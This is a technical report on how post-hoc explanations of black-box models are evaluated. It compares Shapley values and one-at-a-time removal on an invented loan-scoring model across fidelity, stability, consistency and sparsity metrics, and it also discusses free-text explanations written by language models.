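# Judging post-hoc explanations of black-box models: fidelity, stability, consistency and sparsity

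## What a post-hoc explanation is and what can be measured about it

A machine-learning model is a function learned from data. It might turn a loan application into a score, or a photograph into a label. People call it a black box when they can see its outputs but not how it produces them, either because its owner keeps this secret or because the model is too complex to follow. A deep neural network, for example, can have millions of parameters, and even the engineers who trained it cannot trace a decision through them by hand.

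A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. A short points formula needs no such procedure because anyone can work through it by hand. For larger models, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes the explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the original. The approximation can be wrong, so explanations need to be checked separately from the model.

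A good explanation can expose a bad model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Their explanations showed that its predictions depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A bad explanation can hide a model's flaws. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) imagine a diagnostic model that relies on the name of the hospital, while the explanation shown to the doctor lists fever and heart rate, leading the doctor to trust an unreliable prediction.

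The most studied form of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. A rationale is simpler and names a subset of the features as important, without giving them numbers. Researchers designed most explanation quality metrics for feature attribution.

### How the main attribution methods work

Most attribution methods compare the actual input with altered versions of it. A deliberate alteration is called a perturbation, and the most common kind is "removing" a feature. Few models can run with a missing value, so someone has to choose a baseline value to replace it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zero, the population average and a draw from the training data among the usual choices.

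LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small linear model around a single input. It first breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image, and makes many copies with random selections of those parts switched off. It runs the black box on every copy, then fits a linear regression to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original and limiting how many parts the regression can use. The regression's coefficients are the explanation. LIME needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on any model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random sampling of copies as one source of uncertainty in LIME. A second run draws different copies and may return different coefficients.

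SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee, adapts a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. In its simplest form, every feature starts at its baseline value. The features then switch to their actual values one at a time, in some order, and the output moves a little at each step. When features interact, the size of a feature's step depends on which others came before it. The Shapley value therefore averages the steps over every possible order:

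Shapley value of feature i = average over all orders of [ f(earlier features and i switched on) − f(earlier features switched on) ]

There are d! ways to order d features, and in s! × (d − s − 1)! of them, the features that come before the one being scored are exactly a given set of s others. The fraction of orders in which this happens is the weight given to that comparison. The values always add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. Exact calculation takes 2 to the power d evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software then usually works from a sample of the combinations, which reintroduces random variation.

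Gradient methods use the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how much the output would change if that feature changed slightly. The gradient is quick to compute for a neural network, but it requires access to the network's derivatives, which someone who sees only the outputs doesn't have. It can also miss a feature's contribution where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the output differs from 0.

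Two variants average the gradient to avoid such problems. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the result by the distance between them. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so x gets the full credit of 1. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different problem, having found that the gradient of an image classifier can change sharply between pictures that look identical to a human. The method adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

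### A loan score with two explanations

A small invented model makes the differences concrete. It scores loan applications from four yes-or-no features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

s = 0.10 + 0.60 × max(salary proof, savings proof) + 0.20 × clean record + 0.05 × long-held account

The formula takes the maximum because the bank accepts either document as evidence of financial means. One applicant has all four features and scores 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.95. The baseline is 0 on every feature and scores 0.10, so an explanation has to account for the difference of 0.85.

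Explanation A consists of the Shapley values, each of which is a feature's average contribution over the 24 orders in which the four features can be added. The clean record adds 0.20 in every order, and the long-held account adds 0.05. The salary proof adds 0.60 in the 12 orders where it comes before the savings proof and nothing in the other 12, because the maximum is already 1 by then. Its average is therefore 0.30, and the savings proof has the same average by symmetry.

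Explanation B comes from the simpler procedure of removing one feature at a time, keeping the other three, and measuring how far the score falls.

| Feature | Step when added, over 24 orders | A | Score without it | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary proof | 0.60 in 12, 0 in 12 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Savings proof | 0.60 in 12, 0 in 12 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Clean record | 0.20 in 24 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
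| Long-held account | 0.05 in 24 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | 0.85 | | 0.25 |

B's arithmetic is correct: the applicant could have left out either the salary proof or the savings proof without lowering the score. But B omits the main reason for the score. Because either proof can replace the other, removing only one doesn't show how much the two contribute together. Removing both lowers the score by 0.60, to 0.35, and B doesn't report this drop. An applicant who concluded from B that the bank ignores proof of means would be badly misled.

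The gap between A and B is general. *MinShap* (2026), which deals with redundant features, points out that a feature that adds nothing once all the others are known can still have a positive Shapley value, because it contributes in orderings where it is added earlier.

Explanation A also fails to distinguish the real model from one that simply adds 0.30 for the salary proof and 0.30 for the savings proof. Both models give this applicant the same Shapley values, but losing the salary proof would lower the output by 0.30 in the additive model and leave it unchanged in the real one. A reader of A therefore learns that proof of means matters a great deal but cannot learn that one document would do.

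Each of the other methods agrees with one of the two. Integrated gradients agrees with A, but showing this takes an extra step because the two proofs tie at every point on the line from baseline to input, and the maximum has no gradient at a tie. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that the method gives the same attributions for a network with maximum functions as for a smooth approximation of it. A smooth approximation that treats the proofs alike must split the 0.60 evenly.

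LIME can produce A, B or something in between for the same model, depending on the user's setting for "nearby". If LIME fits its linear model to all 16 on-off combinations with equal weight, the coefficients are those of A. If each removed feature divides a combination's weight by nine, so that close neighbours dominate, the coefficient for each proof falls to 0.06. As the neighbourhood narrows further, the coefficient approaches 0, which is B.

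People seem to find A's way of sharing credit natural. Lundberg and Lee told participants a story about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, one dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer. Participants divided the money much more like the Shapley values (3, 2 and 0) than like the output of the rival methods. This is some evidence about what people regard as fair, but weaker evidence about whether an attribution describes a model correctly.

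### Why quality is hard to measure

For most models nobody knows the true importance of each feature, so an explanation cannot be checked against a correct answer. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluation, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that a correct answer would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, and people ask for explanations because they lack that knowledge. Looking at the explanation does not help much either. If a heatmap for a photograph of a bird highlights the sky, the explanation may be bad, or the model may really recognise birds by the sky behind them, and a viewer cannot tell which. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged this problem and, having no ground truth, judged their maps by eye.

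Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the available tests could distinguish between errors in the model, errors in the attribution method, and artefacts of altering the inputs. For example, if a classifier's score drops sharply when a tester blots out some pixels, those pixels may have been important, or the score may have dropped because the classifier was never trained on blotted images. The researchers instead chose axioms, which are properties any sensible method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

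Axioms rule out some attribution methods but don't single out one as the best. In an example from the same paper, a function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, since it alone limits the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind.

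Explanations can be tested on models simple enough to show how important each feature is. Dai and colleagues do this with logistic regression, where each feature's learned weight can serve as its true importance. This check is useful but limited, because even a fully known formula may not give each feature its own importance. The loan formula above, for example, contains no number for the importance of the salary proof, only 0.60 for the two proofs together.

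The Shapley values cannot be treated as true by definition either, because they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with only salary proof on file, the Shapley values for the same model and applicant become (0, 0, 0.20, 0.05), the same as B's. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also constructs cases in which a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction gets a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero. The loan example supports Sarpong and Commey's conclusion that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a set of attributions means little until the reader knows which assumptions produced it.

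### Four qualities that can be measured

Nobody can directly measure whether an explanation is true, so researchers measure properties that a true and usable explanation ought to have. Dai and colleagues identify four such properties.

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Changing a feature that the explanation marks as important should affect the output, and changing the other features should have little effect. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Two nearly identical applicants with nearly identical scores should get nearly identical explanations. Consistency is how closely explanations of the same input agree across repeated runs. Repeated runs of LIME or sampled SHAP can disagree, while A and B are exact calculations and come out the same every time. Sparsity is how few features an explanation uses, or how concentrated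 its attributions are. B is sparser than A because it has two non-zero attributions and A has four.

Dai and colleagues count fidelity, stability and consistency as signs that an explanation is accurate, and sparsity as a sign of how easily a person can understand it. They include stability and consistency because if a method gives very different explanations for the same input, or for similar inputs that the model treats alike, those explanations cannot all be correct.

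That argument gives us reason to distrust an explanation that varies widely, but little reason to trust one that stays the same. A procedure that printed the same four numbers for every applicant would be perfectly stable and perfectly consistent. B has a milder form of this problem, because it is repeatable and short but leaves out most of what produced the score. Of the four properties, only fidelity compares the explanation with the model.

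Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the mathematical definitions of these properties in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. The same property is called robustness in one paper, stability in another and even fidelity in a third. From here on, this report uses the terms as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Other names in the literature |
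|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Match between explanation and model | Faithfulness, correctness, truthfulness |
| Stability | Little change when the input changes slightly | Robustness, continuity, low sensitivity |
| Consistency | Agreement across repeated runs on the same input | Determinism; sometimes a part of stability |
| Sparsity | Few features, or concentrated attributions | Compactness, parsimony; complexity for the opposite |

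"Consistency" and "sensitivity" are also names of axioms. For Lundberg and Lee, "consistency" means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, the feature's attribution must not fall. Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for a desirable property: when the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Some authors also use "consistency" for agreement between explanations of different models trained on the same data. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude this meaning from their definition because two models can reach the same prediction for different reasons.

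## Measuring fidelity: does the explanation match what the model does?

To test fidelity, an evaluator checks whether the explanation is true of the model. If the model has readable weights, the evaluator can compare the attributions with them. Otherwise, the evaluator usually changes the input, runs the model again and sees whether the model's score moves as the explanation implies. This requires choosing which features to change, how many to change at a time and what to replace them with. On the loan model, these choices can reverse the fidelity ranking of explanation A, the Shapley values (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05), and explanation B, the result of removing one feature at a time (0, 0, 0.20, 0.05).

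### Overlap with known weights

The simplest check is the comparison with the learned weights of a logistic regression, which Dai and colleagues call ground truth fidelity. The evaluator picks a number k, lists the k features with the largest attributions and the k features with the largest weights, and counts how many appear on both lists:

ground truth fidelity = (features on both top-k lists) / k

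A score of 1 means that the explanation's top k features are the k features with the largest weights, in any order. With four features and k = 2, a random ranking scores 0.5 on average, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The formula ranks features by signed value, so it may leave out a feature that strongly lowers the model's output. An evaluator who cares about such features should rank by absolute value.

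A feature's attribution can correctly differ from its weight, because the weight describes the whole model and the attribution describes one output. Suppose an additive loan model gives a clean record the weight 0.20, and an applicant doesn't have one. The feature is at its baseline value, so it contributed nothing to this applicant's score. An attribution of 0 is correct, but it can still count as a mistake in the overlap.

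Measuring an explanation's overlap with the features a model is known to use works only for the models that are easiest to explain. In an additive model, Shapley values and one-at-a-time removal give identical numbers, so overlap cannot distinguish the two methods. They differ only when features interact, and then there is no single list of weights to compare them with. Overlap is still worth computing as a first test, because a method that cannot find the important features of a logistic regression is unlikely to find those of a neural network.

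### Fit of a local surrogate

LIME and SHAP both produce a linear formula that approximates the model near one input, and an evaluator can measure how well that formula reproduces the model's outputs. *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, which introduces an evaluation toolkit called LEAF, covers a common version of this test called local fidelity. The evaluator creates neighbours of the input by adding random noise to each feature, scaled to how much that feature varies in the training data, and runs both the model and the formula on every neighbour. LEAF measures their agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the formula's positive predictions that match the model's with the share of the model's positive predictions that the formula reproduces.

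A and B can both be written as linear formulas that give the applicant the correct score of 0.95. A's formula is 0.10 plus its four attributions. B's formula is 0.70 plus 0.20 for the clean record and 0.05 for the long-held account. Because the loan model outputs a score rather than a class, mean squared error can replace F1.

B's formula fits better on the four neighbours that lack exactly one feature. It is right on all four, while A's is wrong by 0.30 on the two that lack a proof, which gives A a mean squared error of 0.045. Over all 16 combinations of features, A fits better. Its error is still 0.045, because it is wrong by 0.30 in the eight cases with exactly one proof, but B's error rises to 0.09 because it is wrong by 0.60 in the four cases with no proof.

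There is no standard way to choose the neighbourhood, and the usual choice favours LIME. LIME fits its formula by minimising the error over a sample of such neighbours, which is the same quantity that local fidelity measures. SHAP compares the input with background values that may lie far away. If LIME beats SHAP on this test, it may be only because LIME optimises the quantity being measured.

LEAF adds a measure called local concordance, which looks at the input alone and keeps only the K features that the reader will see:

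local concordance = max(0, 1 − |model's score − formula's score with K features|)

A full set of Shapley values always has a concordance of 1, because the values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. But readers often see a shortened list. If A shows only the two proofs, its formula gives 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70, and the concordance falls to 0.75.

B's two-feature formula has a perfect concordance of 1, but only because its constant of 0.70 already includes the effect of the proofs. A formula with the constant 0.95 and no features would also have a concordance of 1. Concordance is informative only when all explanations start from the same constant. If both explanations start from the baseline score of 0.10, B reaches 0.35 and its concordance is 0.40.

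### Prediction gap

An evaluator may not need a formula at all, only to know whether the explanation picked out the right features. Dai and colleagues test this for neural networks and other probabilistic classifiers with what they call prediction gap fidelity. The evaluator leaves the k most important features alone, adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to all the others and records how far the predicted probability moves. Repeating this m times and averaging gives the score:

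prediction gap = average over m draws of |h(x) − h(x with noise outside the top k)|

Here h is the model's predicted probability. A small gap is good because it means that changing the features rated unimportant in the explanation has little effect on the prediction. The number of draws affects only the precision of the average. A larger k leaves fewer features to change and usually gives a smaller gap, so two explanations are comparable only at the same k.

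The amount of noise matters more than it may seem. The loan features are yes or no, so suppose that noise switches off each unnamed feature with probability p, and that each explanation names two features. Explanation A names the two proofs and leaves the clean record and the account exposed to noise, so its expected gap is 0.20p + 0.05p = 0.25p. Explanation B names the record and the account and leaves the proofs exposed. The score then falls by 0.60 only if both proofs are switched off, which has probability p², so the expected gap is 0.60p².

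| Chance of switching off each unnamed feature | Gap for A | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.150 |

B scores better than A when the probability is below about 0.42, and worse when it is above. Mild noise rarely removes both proofs in the same draw, so it rarely exposes what B left out. The small disturbances that Dai and colleagues recommend would therefore favour B on this model.

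Reversing the test does not help. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a companion measure that disturbs the top k features and rewards a large change. With two features named, A scores 0.60p² and B scores 0.25p. The higher score switches between A and B at the same probability as before.

### Deletion and insertion curves

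The prediction gap requires a choice of k. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) avoid that choice in *RISE* by working through the whole ranking. They developed their tests for heatmaps of image classifiers. Researchers had often judged these heatmaps by whether the brightest spot fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. That comparison can give a correct explanation a low score. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a heatmap that highlights the road describes the classifier accurately, but its brightest spot falls outside the box.

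Their deletion test removes features from most to least important and plots the predicted probability after each step. If the ranking is right, the probability should drop early, so a small area under the curve is good. Their insertion test starts from an input with everything removed and restores features in the same order. The probability should now rise early, so a large area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines the area as a plain average of the curve over the steps, as do the loan figures below. B gives both proofs 0, so the tests remove or restore them last, in either order.

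| Step | Deletion, A | Deletion, B | Insertion, A | Insertion, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.3875 | 0.5625 | 0.8125 | 0.6375 |

A does better than B on both tests. It does worse at the first deletion step, because removing the salary proof has no effect while the savings proof remains. Removing the savings proof at the second step lowers the score to 0.35. In B's deletion order, both proofs remain until the end, and the score stays at 0.70 for most of the steps.

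A's ranking is the best possible for deletion but not for insertion. Restoring the salary proof, the clean record, the account and then the savings proof gives scores of 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.875. The savings proof adds nothing once the salary proof is there, so putting it last improves the insertion score. On deletion, the same ranking has a mean of 0.625, which is worse than B's. No ranking of these four features can score best on both tests, because deletion scores are better when interchangeable features are next to each other and insertion scores are better when they are separated.

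Møller and colleagues point out that the problem disappears if the best set of n + 1 features always contains the best set of n. The ranking with the best area then also gives the best set at every size. The loan model does not meet this condition for deletion, because the most damaging single feature to remove is the clean record, but the most damaging pair is the two proofs.

Both curves use only the order of the features. If an explanation gave the salary proof 0.84 and the other features 0.007, 0.002 and 0.001, it would get the same scores as A, although it would mislead anyone who read the numbers. A good area therefore supports only the ranking of the features, not the sizes of their values.

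For an image, the evaluator also has to decide what should replace a removed pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion, because blurring would remove too little. A good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred copy of the image, which softens the edges of the restored patches. On a plain background, an oval patch might look like a balloon to the classifier. Altered images may still be unlike anything in the training data.

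*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives a reason to prefer deletion, which starts with the real image and stays close to it, at least in the early steps, whereas insertion from a black canvas starts far from it. The paper also reports that deletion favours sharp heatmaps, while insertion favours spread-out ones because they bring in helpful secondary information sooner. It uses this trend to explain why its own new method did well on deletion, while RISE, the heatmap method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the two tests, did well on insertion. An evaluator who reports only one of the curves may therefore unintentionally favour one style of heatmap.

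It also matters which features a deletion test removes first. The deletion formula of Møller and colleagues starts with the least important features. With the same replacement values, its curve contains the same information as the insertion curve, so reporting both adds nothing. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues starts with the most important features and can disagree with insertion, as it does for the ranking that puts the savings proof last.

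### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers who work with text often have a rationale instead of a full ranking: a few words or sentences that supposedly led to the classification. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They distinguish plausible rationales, which people agree with, from faithful ones, which the model relied on. Agreement with the marked passages tests only plausibility. For fidelity they proposed a pair of measures:

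sufficiency = score on the full input − score with only the named features

comprehensiveness = score on the full input − score without the named features

For both measures, the score is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the features it names should preserve the prediction on their own, and high comprehensiveness, because removing those features should lower the score. Sufficiency is the original score minus the insertion curve's value at k features, and comprehensiveness is the original score minus the deletion curve's value at k.

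| Features named | Sufficiency, A | Sufficiency, B | Comprehensiveness, A | Comprehensiveness, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree when each explanation names only one feature. A names the salary proof, which on its own gives the applicant a score of 0.70, 0.25 below the full score. B names the clean record, which on its own gives 0.30, 0.65 below the full score. Sufficiency therefore favours A. Comprehensiveness favours B, because removing the clean record lowers the score by 0.20, while removing the salary proof doesn't change it. Removal therefore fails to show the salary proof's effect, which is also why B names the clean record instead.

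When each explanation names a second feature, A adds the savings proof. Removing A's two proofs lowers the model's output by 0.60, while removing B's pair, the record and the account, lowers it by only 0.25, so A overtakes B on comprehensiveness.

With three features, sufficiency favors B instead of A. B has no positive attributions left after the record and the account, so a tie-breaking rule picks one of the proofs as its third feature. These three features restore the full 0.95. A uses two of its three places on interchangeable documents and falls 0.05 short. B's perfect score depends on a feature with zero attribution, which is a good reason not to extend a list beyond its non-zero attributions.

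When several features are interchangeable, a list needs only one of them to score well on sufficiency but all of them to score well on comprehensiveness. Sufficiency therefore suits a reader who wants to know what was enough for the decision, while comprehensiveness suits one who wants to know what the decision required, provided that the list is long enough to include all the substitutes.

If every feature raises the model's score, longer lists do better on both measures, and a list of all the features gets the best possible result. Comparisons therefore need lists of equal length. For methods that score every word, according to Shanklin and colleagues, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so that the result depends less on any one cut-off.

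A coarser variant counts changed decisions instead of lost probability. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses it for language models and averages over k. Suppose the bank approves applications that score at least 0.50. If each explanation names one feature, removing A's salary proof or B's clean record leaves the applicant approved, so B loses its advantage. If each names two, removing A's pair lowers the score to 0.35 and the applicant is rejected, while removing B's pair still leaves the applicant approved. This variant may be more relevant to an applicant who only wants to know about approval, but it ignores every change in score that doesn't cross the threshold.

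These two measures have since spread from text to tabular data. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) used them on diabetes and heart disease data to compare a new attribution method with LIME, SHAP and a third method, and reported that the new method did better on both. Removing a feature from a table means replacing it with a baseline value, so the scores depend on that baseline, as Shapley values do. If the baseline applicant already has a salary proof, "removing" both proofs leaves one in place. A's comprehensiveness with two features then drops from 0.60 to 0, which is below B's.

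### Correlation and infidelity

The curves don't use the sizes of the attributions, and neither do sufficiency and comprehensiveness once the features are chosen. But a reader told that the salary proof contributed 0.30 may well take that number seriously, and an evaluator can test it as a prediction.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) measures fidelity with a correlation. The evaluator draws random subsets of features, all the same size, and sets the features in each subset to their baseline values. The score is the correlation, across subsets, between the sum of the attributions and the fall in the model's output. If the explanation is faithful, subsets with larger total attributions should produce larger falls. When there are many features, the evaluator can test only a small sample of the possible subsets, so the score is an estimate.

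Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error:

infidelity = average over perturbations I of ( I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is the list of changes to the features. The product I·φ is the sum of each change times its attribution, which is the predicted fall in the score. The bracket contains the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means every prediction was exact.

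For yes-or-no features that go from 1 to 0, the predicted fall is the sum of the attributions of the removed features. Other features need a conversion first, because a Shapley value covers the whole step from the baseline to the input, while a gradient is a rate per unit of change. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

The table applies both measures to the loan model, using every subset of each size.

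| Features removed together | Infidelity, A | Infidelity, B | Correlation, A | Correlation, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0 | −0.32 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.180 | 0.95 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.360 | – | – |

When one feature is removed at a time, A predicts a fall of 0.30 for each proof, but neither fall happens. Its squared error is 0.09 in two of the four cases, so the average is 0.045. B predicts all four falls exactly. When all four features are removed together, A correctly predicts a fall of 0.85. B predicts 0.25, an error of 0.60, which squares to 0.36. Correlation is undefined in the last row because there is only one way to remove all four features.

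A and B tie at two features because the errors are squared. A is wrong by 0.30 on the four pairs that contain exactly one proof. B is wrong only on the pair of proofs, but by 0.60, and squaring makes that one error count as much as A's four. A has the higher correlation here because B gets the pair with the largest fall wrong. Correlation also ignores scale, so halving every number in A would leave its correlation unchanged but worsen its infidelity when all four features are removed.

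Yeh and colleagues proved which attributions minimise infidelity for several kinds of perturbation, which explains the results in the table. If the perturbation removes one feature at a time, the best explanation is the one obtained by removing one feature at a time. B therefore had to score 0 in the first row, because the test repeats the procedure that produced it. If the perturbation changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best explanation approaches the gradient. If it removes random subsets of features, under a particular weighting that requires the explanation to predict exactly the effect of removing all features, the best explanation is the Shapley values.

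When the only perturbation moves the whole input to the baseline, any attributions that add up to the full difference get a perfect score of 0. Explanation A does, but so would an explanation that gave the long-held account 0.85 and the other three features nothing. A perfect score in the last row therefore shows that the total is right, but not that the credit went to the right features.

The choice of perturbation can therefore determine in advance which explanation scores best. It needs a justification independent of the metric, such as which changes are realistic for that kind of data. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain. They also suggest adding noise to the baseline so that the score does not depend on one exact reference point.

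The purpose of the explanation can also provide a justification, though it may not be sufficient. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting those reasons by Shapley values, measured against the profile of an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues consider an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the predicted risk by 4 points, though neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

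Shapley values split the 4 points equally between the short history and the high credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries instead. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either the late payments or the inquiries would. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice. Single-feature removal, the procedure behind B, gives the more useful answer here.

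In the loan example it gives the less useful one, because the loan score needs only one of the two proofs, while the lender's penalty needs both factors. Shanklin and colleagues accept that removing one factor at a time credits neither when either is enough, and they do not propose a general rule. But they argue for choosing a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, since the notice should show people where they fell short of qualifying.

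### Free-text explanations

Language models often give their explanations in sentences, which have no attributions to add up or rank but can still imply predictions. Suppose an explanation of the loan score reads, "The applicant proved financial means, and either document would have been enough." This implies that the score will hold if the salary proof is removed and drop if both proofs are removed. The model gives 0.95 and 0.35 in these cases, so both predictions are right. An explanation stating that each proof added 0.30 wrongly implies that the score will fall to 0.65 without the salary proof. The first explanation states the either/or rule directly, which four separate attributions cannot do.

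In this approach, called counterfactual simulatability, an evaluator reads the explanation, predicts what the model will do on new cases that the explanation bears on, and compares the predictions with what the model does. Chen and colleagues applied it in 2024 to language models' explanations of their own behaviour, and Limpijankit and colleagues extended it in 2025 to longer text generation. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and generality is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. Both matter, because the explanation "a long-held account raises the score slightly" is precise about the loan model but leaves out nearly all of its behaviour.

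Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built an automated version. The models they explain are programs trained to play Crafter, an open-world survival game, rather than language models. One program seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model writes an explanation of what the program did in a given situation. An evaluator, also a language model, derives five predictions from the explanation, each pairing an edit to the situation with the action that should follow. The program then plays each edited situation, and the score is the fraction of predictions that match its actions.

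Kim and colleagues tested their own method, FAX, on 41 scenarios. FAX breaks a draft explanation into claims, checks them by running the program and drops those that fail. It scored 0.46, while the best alternative, a dashboard that displays the output of several explanation tools, scored 0.20. A language model without tools scored 0.14, but a language-model judge gave its text 0.98 for relevance and 0.99 for fluency, so readers would have seen little sign of the low score in the writing itself.

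FAX's gain probably comes from testing its claims, since a version that only reflected on its draft and rewrote it scored 0.18. But FAX tests its claims by editing situations and running the program, and the metric scores them in nearly the same way, so FAX has an advantage similar to LIME's on local fidelity. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with a method that could make the same number of extra runs without targeting particular claims. A score of 0.46 also does not mean that 46% of the statements were true. Each explanation is tested on predictions derived from its own claims, so a text with a few simple claims may get an easier test.

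Prior knowledge can also inflate a simulation score. Kim and colleagues ran a related test on classifiers for diabetes, credit and criminal reoffending, asking whether a change to the input would raise or lower the predicted probability. Guessing gives 0.5. The language model with no tools for examining the classifiers scored 0.74, slightly above FAX at 0.70. It could draw on general knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes, which the classifiers had also learned.

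To check this, the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. On the reoffending data, the score of the model without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54, close to guessing. FAX averaged 0.71 over the three retrained classifiers. The result varied between datasets, and retraining changes a classifier in other ways, but it supports the precaution of testing on models that behave differently from what a well-informed reader would expect.

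Choosing a fidelity test is also a problem for language models' explanations of their own answers. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked such explanations with two recent fidelity metrics and used the top-ranked ones as worked examples in later prompts. The two metrics often gave substantially different rankings, and the choice of metric affected how much the selected examples helped the models answer new questions.

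## When fidelity scores mislead or disagree

A fidelity score can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. A good explanation may score badly if the test gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data. Some tests would also give almost any explanation a high score, including a poor one. Two reasonable metrics can also rank the same explanations differently, as Dhaini and colleagues found. Evaluators can check for each of these problems and at least partly fix most of them.

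### Inputs the model never saw

Most fidelity tests remove features and record how the model's score changes. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that the score may drop because the altered input is unusual, not because the features are gone. One warning sign is that removing random features lowers the score nearly as much as removing those the explanation ranks highest.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The evaluator explains every image in the training and test sets and replaces the highest-ranked share of pixels in each with an average colour. The evaluator then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because both sets contain patches of this colour, the test images resemble those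 the network was trained on. If accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the remaining pixels could not supply.

Networks retrained on images with most pixels removed at random kept much of their accuracy. This suggests that much of the drop in an ordinary deletion test occurs because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. Several popular explanation methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than chance at choosing which pixels to remove. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, did not help, but squaring them before averaging did.

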